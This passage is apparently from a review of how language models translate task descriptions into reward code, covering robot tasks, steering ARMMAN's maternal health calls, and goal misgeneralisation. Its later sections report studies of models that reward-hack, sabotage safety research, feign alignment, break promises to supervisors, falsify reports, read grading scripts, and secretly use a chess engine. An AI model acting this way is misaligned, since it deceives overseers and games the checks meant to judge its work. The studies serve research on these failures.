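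ARPG's procedure revises the code after crashes but does not use training results to improve it. *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pipeline that does use training results, and can keep revising the reward until the policy reaches a target success rate. Its policies succeeded in 88.5% to 100% of simulated trials on four Isaac Lab manipulation tasks. The tasks and the model differ from ARPG's, so the feedback may not fully explain these success rates.

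HARBOR also checks each stage before starting the next. Without these checks, the stage that connects the learning algorithm reported success in all ten runs of a cube-pushing task but left a fault undetected in the code that renders the robot's behaviour. Reward writing then succeeded in six of the ten runs, compared with nine when the checks were in place.

### What the counts can't show

ARPG's first measure depends partly on its third, because the paper automatically counts a run's formulation as correct if its policy succeeds. One researcher judged the remaining formulations against a checklist, without knowing which system had produced them. Of ARPG's 48 correct formulations, 36 counted because the policy succeeded. The other 12 passed the checklist, out of 14 the researcher judged.

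This hides errors that cancel each other out. ARPG's scoring would record a correct formulation and a successful policy for the delivery robot whose unrequested collision penalty made up for the manager's omission.

Ten runs per task also leave wide margins of error. The paper gives 95% Wilson intervals. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends these for small samples because the usual formula gives a zero-width interval when every run succeeds or every run fails. Zero successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%, and four successes with a rate between 17% and 69%.

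ARPG produced nine correct humanoid formulations and Claude Code produced none, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in walking policies, four against none, is less certain. If the two systems were equally good, one of them would still get all four successes about 9% of the time. Across all five tasks, ARPG had 36 successes and Claude Code had 13, which is hard to attribute to chance. On Lift, some correct programs that ran still failed in training, but the underlying chance that such a program trains successfully could be anywhere from about 19% to 73%.

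### Repairs that break other parts

ARPG tries to catch errors before they reach the code. Each instance rates its confidence in what it has written, and if the rating is low, a separate checker looks for faults and sends it back. The paper tested ARPG without this step, and also with the step but with the parts of the formulation written in parallel instead of in order. The counts are again correct, ran and succeeded:

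| Task | Full ARPG | No error correction | Written in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 6 | 3, 9, 1 |
| Humanoid | 9, 7, 4 | 3, 10, 3 | 1, 10, 1 |
| Reach | 9, 9, 9 | 5, 8, 1 | 0, 10, 0 |

Error correction made a large difference on Reach. On Humanoid it raised the number of correct formulations from three to nine but added only one successful policy. Three more programs failed to run, and more of the correct formulations failed in training. With so few runs this could be chance, but improving one stage doesn't guarantee a similar gain in successful policies.

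Parallel writing did worse still, with no successes on Reach or Lift, even though nearly all the programs ran. An instance that writes the reward without seeing the list of observations can easily rely on something the policy never observes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of language models did 39% to 70% worse than a single model on a sequential planning task. Models working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central model checked the work. ARPG also uses a group of models on a sequential problem, yet it easily beat a single GPT-5.2 that could revise its code after crashes, which succeeded in 11 of 50 runs. This is probably partly because ARPG's models work in order.

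Repairing one part can also invalidate another. If a repair changes the observed speed from the simulator's axes to the robot's own, a reward that was correct a moment ago may now use the wrong speed. The paper calls this error reintroduction. Let p be the chance that a part is faulty, α the chance that a round of repair fixes a faulty part, and β the chance that it breaks a sound one. After one round, the chance of a fault is

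(1 − α)p + β(1 − p)

Repeated rounds bring this to β/(α + β), not to zero.

An audit of 50 humanoid runs allows a rough estimate. The checker stepped in 60 times, with seven checklist items each time, or 420 items in all. Of the 204 items that failed beforehand, the repairs fixed 130, or 64%. Of the 216 that passed, the repairs broke 30, or 14%. The share of items that passed rose from 51% to 75%. If those rates stayed the same, further rounds would level off with about 18% of items still failing, and a draft that started out better than that would on average get worse. (The fit is loose. The paper's β covers damage to other parts of the formulation, while the audit looked inside the part under repair.)

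Repair does more harm in some other settings. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) found that when a language model diagnosed the faults, repair broke 11.8% of the formal specifications that were initially correct, and broke more than it fixed. With rule-based diagnosis, repair broke only 1.3%. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) found that when language models looked for bugs in solutions to programming problems, the damage to correct programs was at least as large as the improvement to incorrect ones.

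ARPG limits such damage by repairing only the parts in which the model has low confidence and leaving the accepted earlier parts unchanged. However, a mistake made with high confidence never reaches the checker. The checker could have intervened at 350 points in the humanoid runs. It did not intervene at 290 of them, and the audit did not cover those 290.

### A deliberately vague description

The paper also removed the precise objectives, constraints and other cues from the humanoid description and ran each system ten more times. It reports only the number of correct formulations:

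| System | Detailed description | Vague description |
|---|---|---|
| ARPG | 9 | 8 |
| Codex | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini-3, single attempt | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, single attempt | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 |

ARPG ran on GPT-5.0 in the vague test and on GPT-5.2 in the detailed one, so its two figures aren't strictly comparable. Codex improved from one success in the detailed test to seven in the vague one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time, but this is the most striking of five comparisons, which makes the evidence weaker. The paper suggests that a short description lets Codex use its existing knowledge of walking robots, while a long one adds constraints and details that are hard to reconcile.

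If that is right, the result depends on the task being familiar. The checklist for Humanoid requires an episode of 16 to 20 seconds and a height below which the robot counts as fallen. Someone who just wants a robot to walk is unlikely to have thought about either, and a model that supplies suitable values is probably recalling a standard version of the task. Recall wouldn't tell it how much a particular building manager minds near-collisions.

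ARPG's checker intervened most often on the objective and the choice of variables, and less often on the physical constraints, many of which the system can infer from the robot's file. The vague description therefore caused the most doubt about what counted as success. It is unknown whether the eight formulations would have produced walking robots. With the detailed description, nine correct formulations produced only four walking robots.

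## Health calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, calls pregnant women and new mothers with recorded health advice matched to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. Each message lasts a minute or two. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can call women to encourage them to keep listening, but only a small number each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-year project to choose whom the health workers should call.

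Related papers examine whether a health worker could steer which mothers get calls by typing a request, which a language model would turn into reward code. The number of calls is fixed, so any reward that sends more of them to one group takes them from another. A mistake in the reward can therefore change who gets called, whereas a mistake in a robot's reward affects how well the robot does one job.

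### Choosing whom to call

The researchers model the problem as a restless bandit. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler chooses which arms to pull. Each woman is an arm, and calling her counts as pulling it. The bandit is "restless" because women start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls them.

A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Each woman has four probabilities of being engaged the next week, one for each combination of whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. The standard reward is 1 for each engaged woman each week.

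Finding the best schedule for thousands of women is computationally intractable, so planners usually rely on a shortcut called the Whittle index. A woman's index is the smallest hypothetical subsidy for not calling her this week that would make calling and not calling equally attractive to the planner. Health workers call the women with the highest indices. The index is low for women who would keep listening anyway and for women whom a call would not persuade.

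Reward code influences who gets called by giving a higher reward for some women's listening. If it triples the reward for a woman's listening, her index triples because the subsidy must triple too. Reward code in this problem therefore usually amounts to one multiplier per woman.

### From a request to a multiplier

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these systems. Gemini Pro, a Google model, receives the request and a list of 43 facts about each woman, such as her age bracket, schooling, income and preferred time for calls. It writes several reward programs, and the system trains a policy on each in simulation. For each policy, a report shows how much of the total listening came from each age, income and education group. Gemini reads the reports and picks the best program, a choice Eureka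 made by fitness score. It then uses that program as an example for the next round.

Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests and wrote their own reference code for each. On their scale, random calls score 0 and a policy trained on the reference code scores 1. The refined programs averaged 0.92, the first drafts 0.85 and the standard reward 0.57.

The reference code is also a debatable translation of the requests. Every request began "While still prioritizing all" and asked for only a slight preference for some group. The reference code gives a reward of 2.1 when a favoured woman listens and 0.1 when anyone else does, so a favoured woman counts 21 times as much. For the request about the oldest women, one refined program used rewards of 1.2 and 1, which seems much closer to "slightly".

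"Low" is also poorly defined, so a health worker's request to "prioritize low-income beneficiaries" could be coded in more than one way. For a request about low income, the reference code favours women in the bracket from 0 to 5,000 (presumably rupees a month). For a request about "the absolute lowest earners", it favours everyone with an income up to 10,000, as well as women with no income, whom the code for the first request leaves out. The difference is large, since in a simulation in *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) the 0 to 5,000 bracket accounted for 15% of all listening and the next bracket for another 43%.

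The same paper prints two candidate programs for "Focus on those with high education". One gives every woman the same reward whether or not she listens, so it provides no reason to call anybody. Gemini rejected it and chose the other, which rewards listening by graduates and gives nothing for women with postgraduate degrees. In another printed example, the code for "young mothers" rewards feature number 7, which in the accompanying list means having completed sixth to ninth grade. (Number 7 is the youngest age group in the earlier system's list, so this may be a slip in preparing the figure.)

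An especially vague request asked Gemini to infer which women might have technical difficulty reaching the phone. Behari and colleagues took this to mean women whose phone belongs to their husband or family. In one round, Gemini chose between two programs. The first favoured women aged 31 to 50 without their own phone. Gemini chose the second, which gave points mainly for being young, with a few for speaking Gujarati or using a family phone. Under this program, a 25-year-old with her own phone scores 5, while a 35-year-old who depends on her husband's phone scores 1.

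The simulation report gave the language model little reason to do otherwise, because women without their own phone accounted for nearly the same share of the listening under both programs, 65.3% under the first and 66.2% under the second. The misunderstanding was visible in the code but not in the outcome figures.

### Two programs for one sentence

Now suppose the health worker asks for two groups: "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". Verma and colleagues show with unnamed features that such a sentence has at least two natural translations. With these groups filled in, and each quantity equal to 1 or 0, they are:

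```
reward = engaged * low_income * older
reward = engaged * low_income + engaged * older
```

In the first program, "and" describes women who are both poor and older, while in the second it joins two groups, poor women and older women.

| Woman | Multiplier when multiplying | Multiplier when adding |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income and older | 1 | 2 |
| Low-income only | 0 | 1 |
| Older only | 0 | 1 |
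| Neither | 0 | 0 |

An invented example with 2,100 women and 210 calls shows who gets them. In this example, 100 women are both low-income and older, 500 are low-income but not older, 300 are older but not low-income, and 1,200 are neither. The standard index is 0.3 for women who are older but not low-income and 0.2 for everyone else.

Under the multiplying program, the 100 women in both groups come first. Everyone else has an index of zero, so the program doesn't determine who gets the other 110 calls. Under the adding program, the women in both groups again come first, with an index of 0.4. The women who are older but not low-income have an index of 0.3 and get all 110 remaining calls. The 500 women who are low-income but not older get none, although the code weights both groups equally.

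Doubling the weight on low income reverses the result. The low-income women's index rises to 0.4, so they get the 110 calls and the women who are only older get none. The calls switch groups at a weight of 1.5. In a real population, women within each group differ, so the calls would shift more gradually, but the person who typed the request still can't tell which group the code's weight favors.

Verma and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in their simulations. The Decision-Language Model sometimes chose a program that greatly helped one requested group and harmed the other, even when another candidate would have been better for both.

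### Women the request does not mention

A request to prioritize one group can also affect other groups. When Verma and colleagues gave the older system the request "Prioritize agents with low income", the chosen reward increased listening among low-income women and reduced it among highly educated women. This can happen even if the code does not mention education. If few highly educated women have low incomes, raising the multipliers of low-income women moves highly educated women down the list.

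A reviewer could compare such code with the request line by line and find nothing wrong. The loss is visible only in the simulated outcomes, and only to someone who checks them by education. The women at the bottom of the list still receive every recorded message and can request a call themselves, so their loss is limited to extra encouragement. A later section discusses who is responsible for harm to people outside the request.

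How much educated women lose depends on an assumption about how much calls help them. The simulations use real records to estimate how women's listening changes without calls, but too few women had received calls to estimate the effect of calling reliably, so Verma and colleagues generated those effects from a formula. In all three of their datasets based on real records, a call helps more the older and better educated a woman is, and less the higher her income. Other things being equal, the standard reward would therefore tend to favour educated women, so they have more to lose when priorities change. If real calls help them less than the formula assumes, the side effect would probably be smaller.

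### Choosing by a social welfare function

Verma and colleagues' own system, the Social Choice Language Model, separates writing reward programs from choosing among them. Gemini Pro writes 20 programs, in five rounds of four. An adjudicator then scores each program on each part of the request and combines the scores using a rule the user selects, which economists call a social welfare function. The process is like an election in which the programs are the candidates and the parts of the request are the voters.

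In the main version, the scores come from simulation. The older system writes a separate reward program for each part of the request. The adjudicator then measures how much reward each candidate's policy earns under that program, compared with the standard policy. If the language model misreads "low" when writing these programs, the scores will contain the same misreading.

The rules all belong to one family. With scores s₁ to sₙ, the welfare of a program is

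((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, which ranks programs by the sum of their scores. As p approaches 0, the ranking becomes that of the product, and as p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. Here is an invented example with two groups, where 1 means no change from the standard policy:

| Program | Low-income | Older | Sum | Product | Minimum |
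|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.45 | 0.85 | **2.30** | 1.23 | 0.85 |
| B | 1.25 | 1.02 | 2.27 | **1.28** | 1.02 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.08 | 2.18 | 1.19 | **1.08** |

Each rule selects a different program. Using the sum leads to a program with a 15% loss for older women and a large gain elsewhere. The program selected using the minimum keeps results similar across groups, but most of that gain is lost.

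The main test simulated 2,100 women over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week. It used 12 requests that each named two groups, and ran each on 15 simulated populations. The final measure was the percentage change in a group's listening compared with the standard reward:

| System and selection rule | Sum of the two groups' changes | Worse-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.2 | −5.3 |
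| Social Choice, sum | +21.5 | +2.2 |
| Social Choice, product | +20.6 | +2.1 |
| Social Choice, minimum | +11.5 | +2.1 |
| Social Choice, sum, scores from a language model | +8.7 | −6.5 |

The older system left the worse-served of the two requested groups 5.3% below where it would have been with no request. The new system avoided this loss when simulation supplied the scores. When Gemini rated the programs from 1 to 5 instead, the worse-served group lost 6.5% under the sum rule and 1.6% under the minimum rule.

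When the scores came from simulation, choosing by the minimum lowered total gain by ten points without helping the worse-served group. One possible reason is that "low" and "high" were defined differently in the scoring programs and the final measure. The final measure counted only women with the most extreme value, such as the lowest income bracket.

An appendix to the paper repeats the measurement with the three most extreme values. The gain of 21.5 then becomes a loss of 3.4, and the older system's gain of 6.2 becomes a loss of 8.7. The rewards and simulations are the same, and the systems scored by simulation still perform better, but the requested groups are now worse off than if the health worker had made no request. This can happen because the three lowest income brackets include most of the women, and favouring a few of them lowers total listening. Whether the request succeeded still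 depends on how one interprets a word that it didn't define.

Choosing the rule is also difficult because, as Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, the resulting policies can be highly sensitive to the exponent p. They propose computing a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every p up to 1. A charity could then compare the outcomes of these policies without first choosing p.

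### Asking for fairness and selecting for it

An obvious remedy for the side effect on educated women is to ask the language model to avoid it. Verma and colleagues tried this on all 18 requests, 12 with two groups and six with one. They also tried changing the adjudicator's rule by adding a "voter" for each characteristic the request did not mention. Each voter favors programs that leave the distribution of listening unchanged.

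They measured the unintended shift by the earth mover's distance, which depends on how much listening must move between education levels to turn one distribution into the other, and how far. Moving listening from graduates to women who never went to school therefore counts for more than moving the same amount one level down.

| System | Change for requested groups (%) | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
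| Decision-Language Model | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Decision-Language Model, fairness wording added | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| Social Choice | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| Social Choice, fairness in the selection rule | 15.4 | 0.099 |

(The heading in the paper calls the first measure a sum over the requested groups, but the text calls it an average.)

The fairness wording removed the whole benefit of the request and reduced the side effects only from 0.302 to 0.276, a drop small enough to be chance. Putting fairness into the selection rule cut the shift by about two thirds, and the gain rose from 13.1 to 15.4, though that rise could also be chance.

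The printed prompt gives Gemini the information it needs, including an explanation of unintended shifts and the standard policy's results for comparison. But Gemini has to compare long lists of numbers, weigh them against the request, and name one program, all in a single answer, whereas the adjudicator calculates the distances exactly. A current model that could run its own calculations might do much better than this early version of Gemini, so the result is weak evidence about fairness wording in general.

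Someone still has to think of each concern and add it to the adjudicator's rule. The adjudicator protected the distribution of education because the researchers had data on education and included it. A shift between villages, or between women with and without a supportive family, would not have affected any score.

### When the scores are wrong

Verma and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from inaccurate scores. Let a be a number between 0 and 1, and suppose every reported score lies between a times and 1/a times the true one. Then the chosen program's welfare falls short of the best candidate's by at most a fraction

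1 − a²

The proof applies the factor *a* twice. The winner's true welfare is at least *a* times its reported welfare. Its reported welfare is at least as high as the best candidate's, which is at least *a* times that candidate's true welfare. The winner therefore has at least *a*² times the best candidate's true welfare, so the loss is at most 19% if *a* is 0.9 and at most 51% if *a* is 0.7. The factor of 2 in the delivery robot's bound arose in the same way.

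The theorem requires all scores to be positive. The simulation scores in the experiments are percentage changes, which can be negative, and the fairness scores run from 0 to 1, with the worst candidate at exactly 0. The proof therefore does not directly cover the scores the system used. It also compares the winner only with the other 19 programs. If all 20 treat postgraduates as uneducated, the winner will too, even if the scores are perfect.

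### What has reached real mothers

ARMMAN began using a restless bandit in April 2022, and the project ended in the summer of 2025. *Decisions and Deployment* reports that more than 350,000 mothers benefited. It describes the fixed reward, 1 for an engaged woman and 0 otherwise, and mentions steering by language model only as related research. The Decision-Language Model and Social Choice Language Model papers both state that nobody deployed their systems.

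Field trials support the fixed version. In a trial of 23,003 women, calls scheduled by the bandit reduced the loss of engagement by 32% over seven weeks, compared with no calls. A later trial of 9,000 women compared two ways of training the model that predicts how each woman will respond. Training it for accurate predictions produced the more accurate model but reduced the loss by 10%, while training it directly for the quality of the resulting call schedule reduced the loss by 31%.

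Listening is also only a proxy for health. In a survey three months after the expected delivery date, women whom the system had selected and health workers had called scored 0.31 for still taking calcium, compared with 0.24 for similar women who got no call. For iron, the scores were 0.28 and 0.23, a difference that could more easily be due to chance. These results suggest that listening is a reasonable proxy for the population as a whole, but they don't show that it works equally well for every group a health worker might want to favour.

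Work on typed requests has continued, but apparently none of it has been used in the field. *PRIORITY2REWARD*, by Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, presents an application that takes in health workers' preferences. *VORTEX* (2025) keeps the organisation's existing reward and adds only an extra term written by a language model, so a bad term need not completely displace the original objective. ARMMAN's *Q3 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026) describes a different use of AI, a chatbot that helps health workers manage high-risk pregnancies.

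Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, trained a small open model to write the rewards, partly because charities may be unable to send sensitive data to a large commercial one. They tested it in simulation, again with 2,100 women and 210 calls. Given the request "Prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries", one version wrote code that added a bonus of 3 for the right age, 2 for little schooling and 1 for a low income. A middle-aged woman with little schooling and a low income therefore gets the same total bonus as a well-educated, better-off woman of 25.

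Kim and colleagues' improved training method, designed to make the model more cautious about ambiguous requests, removed the income bonus but kept the one for little schooling. They suggest that the model uses schooling and income as indirect signs of youth, although each woman's age bracket is in the data. (As printed, the bonuses apply whether or not a woman listens, so taken literally they would not change who gets a call. The table probably leaves out a factor.)

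## Policies that learn a different goal from the one in the code

Most of the failures described so far came from errors in the description or the reward code. In CoinRun, a simple video game, both were correct, but the policy still learned the wrong goal. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well policies perform on unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and only collecting the coin earns a reward.

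In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on game levels with a coin at the end until it reached the coin reliably. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The policy generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skill and misgeneralised only the goal.

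Nobody could have discovered this by inspecting the reward code. A program that rewarded reaching the right-hand end would have given the same reward at the same moment as the actual code on every training level, so with the same random seed, training would have produced exactly the same policy.

Running the reward code on levels with the coin in a different place would have exposed the problem, because the policy scores badly there. But a search like Eureka's usually computes the fitness score in the same simulator used for training, and if the coin is always in the same place in that simulator, the policy will look excellent in both its scores and its videos.

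Even when a test moves the coin, the success rate can be misleading, because a character running right often bumps into the coin anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a policy trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained policy being better at staying alive.

### How much variation is enough

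The obvious remedy is to vary the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the policy pursued the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the policy to pursue coins anywhere.

In a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to considerably enlarge the region where the cheese could appear before the policy stopped relying on location. A designer therefore can't know in advance how much variation is enough, and first has to guess what to vary. A language model that chooses what to vary, as GPT-4 did in DrEureka, could also vary the goal's position, but only if it identified that position as something that might matter.

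Policies can also learn goals that nobody rewarded. In another maze, opening a chest uses up a key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the policy still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory at the top of the screen. An engineer watching this would probably search the reward code for a misplaced bonus, like the one Haiku once gave for holding a key, but this code has no such bonus.

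Looking inside the trained system may not reveal the policy's goal either. The algorithm in these experiments trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the end wall, which suggests the wall was the goal. But when Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall, the policy kept running right in all 114 cases.

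In one experiment, a policy trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It's unclear whether this was a mistake, because the training reward was compatible with either goal, reaching lines or reaching yellow things. A sentence of description could have specified which one the person wanted, but this policy didn't take text as input.

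### When the policy can read the description

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is itself the policy, and its observations include the task description. If training rewards something the description doesn't ask for, the model has the information to detect the mismatch.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a November 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with tests that a program could pass without solving the problem. The models learned these shortcuts and then began to misbehave in other ways. In separate evaluations, they sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and feigned agreement with the aims of their training. No language model had written the rewards from a task description, so the study covers only the last stage, in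 which a policy is trained on the reward.

The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried was rewording the training prompt to permit the shortcuts. The models kept taking them but did not develop the broader misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, along with hints about the shortcuts. By the end of training, the model took a shortcut nearly every time. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour into a single score. In one of these measures, the model is a trading assistant that can expand its own role if it invents a compliance violation by a human colleague.

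Five ordinary training runs produced scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Other runs used prompts with wording such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models from those runs still took the shortcuts, but they scored very similarly to models that had never learned to take them.

The reward was the same in both conditions, so the reward code alone cannot determine how far the damage spreads. The permissive prompt is also a worse description of what the developer wants, because a developer who wants working programs doesn't want the model to game the tests. This second error agrees with the faulty reward and partly cancels its effects, removing much of the harm outside the task but leaving the programs as useless as before. A reviewer who compared the prompt with the developer's wishes might well delete the line that reduced the harm.

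In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models trained with an added line in the prompt exploited a loophole almost 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the line after training, the models hardly ever exploited the loophole.

It is uncertain how widely these results hold. Jose and Stastny mention an outside replication in which permission had no measurable benefit. The spread also varies, and some attempts to produce it in open models have found little or none.

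The effect of permission also seems to depend on how the model receives it. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when an opponent argued against it. But after learning the shortcuts under an ordinary prompt, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, worse than in any of the five runs without the documents. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of five and four, only the actual division gives a difference this large, so p = 1/126, or 0.008.

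Part of the increase came from the documents, which had already made the model worse on one test before it learned any shortcuts. The difference remains without that test (p = 0.016). A model's stated opinion of shortcuts is evidently a poor predictor of what it will learn from taking them.

### Following the grader

A model that writes good programs may be doing what its developers want or what it expects the grader, the program that scores its answers, to reward. When the two agree, we can't tell from its behaviour which it is doing, just as we couldn't tell from CoinRun's training levels whether an agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026), gives a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends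 on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

In an experiment, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about what its grader and OpenAI's leadership prefer. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. The documents left out how models respond to these preferences, so that the copies would have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers did not put the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test.

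Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The models were saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. This is how often they broke the promise:

| What the documents stated | Early in training | Late in training |
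|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |

Changing the grader's supposed preference roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70.

The late version already broke promises about 87% of the time before it saw the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. It largely stopped after seeing documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. Documents that said OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty but the grader rewarded the opposite made almost no difference. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

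Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four saved versions of the model and 14 sets of tasks, the grader's preference had more influence on average as training went on. When the documents instead gave users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law conflicting preferences, the differences in their influence changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the grader's influence grew simply because later versions were better at learning from documents.

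Training on shortcuts had a similar effect. On short programming tasks, the grader's supposed preference shifted the coding style of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack its tests. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, training on shortcuts raised the shift from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the shortcuts these models had learned, so the change seems broader than a habit of using those shortcuts.

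Information gets lost in the earlier stages of the chain, but a reward-seeking model can do something other than what was intended even when it has all the information. In one published example, the late version of o3 recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, then made a promise and broke it. A fuller description of what leadership wanted would have given the model no new information.

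Reward-seeking could also make small errors in reward code more harmful. The o3 versions searched for and read the grading script in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. A policy that can read the reward code may find a flaw that would otherwise have gone unnoticed because training was weak.

The evidence on how reward-seeking develops comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody measured. The behaviour may not come from a single goal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models pursue apparent success mostly through a mix of motives that did well in training. Such a mix could also produce the gap between 87% and 9%.

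### Visible and hidden reward

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test games from 2017, into text. Several of the games have two scores, a visible reward that the policy receives and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the policy receives visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps.

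Four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, were trained directly on the visible reward. The two larger models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero, where completing laps would have earned about 50. Before training, all four models had scored near the bottom on both rewards, with no comparable gap between the two.

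The visible reward may not have favoured stepping back and forth over completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the game and earned a visible reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. If the figures are comparable, the reward code barely distinguishes the two behaviours. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to the models finding the back-and-forth trick at once and never trying a lap. The reward code and the models' limited search for better behaviour therefore both contributed to the failure.

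In Absent Supervisor, the policy loses visible reward for taking a shortcut only while a supervisor is present, but it always loses hidden reward. A gap between visible and hidden scores also opened up in this game, although the hidden score improved. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 visible and 10 hidden in two of its three runs, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25 before its training was complete. The gap was about 15 in both cases, but the larger model did better on the hidden reward, which is the designer's standard. In this game, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the policy's use of the shortcut.

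A good hidden score can also be accidental. In a game with a tile that may switch the policy off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum because it misidentified the tile as something to collect and so never avoided it.

The models may have failed because the prompts never stated the goal, leaving them only the grid and the reward to go on. Çağatan and Zhao tested this with Qwen3-235B-Instruct, again without training. Telling it to complete laps raised its hidden score in Boat Race from −9 to 22, less than half of what the Thinking version achieved with no stated goal. The missing description explains a good part of this model's failure but not all of it. Çağatan and Zhao report no training run with the goal stated, so a clear description might have kept the trained models on the track.

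### A chess test with one phrase changed

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) changed only the task description, not the model. The test came from an earlier experiment with Astra, an OpenAI model. The prompt described an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" against a strong opponent, and only a win scored. The computer also had a chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned it in its final answer.

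Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short file defining it as what the model can work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. The file did not mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read it at the start of each of five runs, never touched the engine and lost every game. Hoang went on to try 41 variations and gave the most promising ones ten fresh runs each. Some of the results were:

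| Wording | Runs that used the engine |
|---|---|
| "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "your own ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "your own reasoning", with no definition | 1 of 10 |
| A linked file reading "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The change is too large to attribute to chance, even with only five runs. The 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 43% for 0 of 5 and 84% to 100% for 20 of 20.

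Hoang reads this as a fault in the description. Developers train models like Astra to use tools, so "your ability" could reasonably include the tools at hand, and missing an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. But Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves. Most people would understand that without a definition, which suggests a fault in the policy. The scoring rule is also partly at fault, because it gave no reward for an honest loss to an opponent that Astra could rarely beat unaided.

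The result also has more than one possible explanation. Astra may have misunderstood the task at first and then followed the clarified instruction, even though it lost every game as a result. Or it may have taken the definition as a sign of what a grader would check. Højmark and colleagues kept their statements about the grader out of the prompt because of this ambiguity, and Hoang's test did not include paired copies like theirs.

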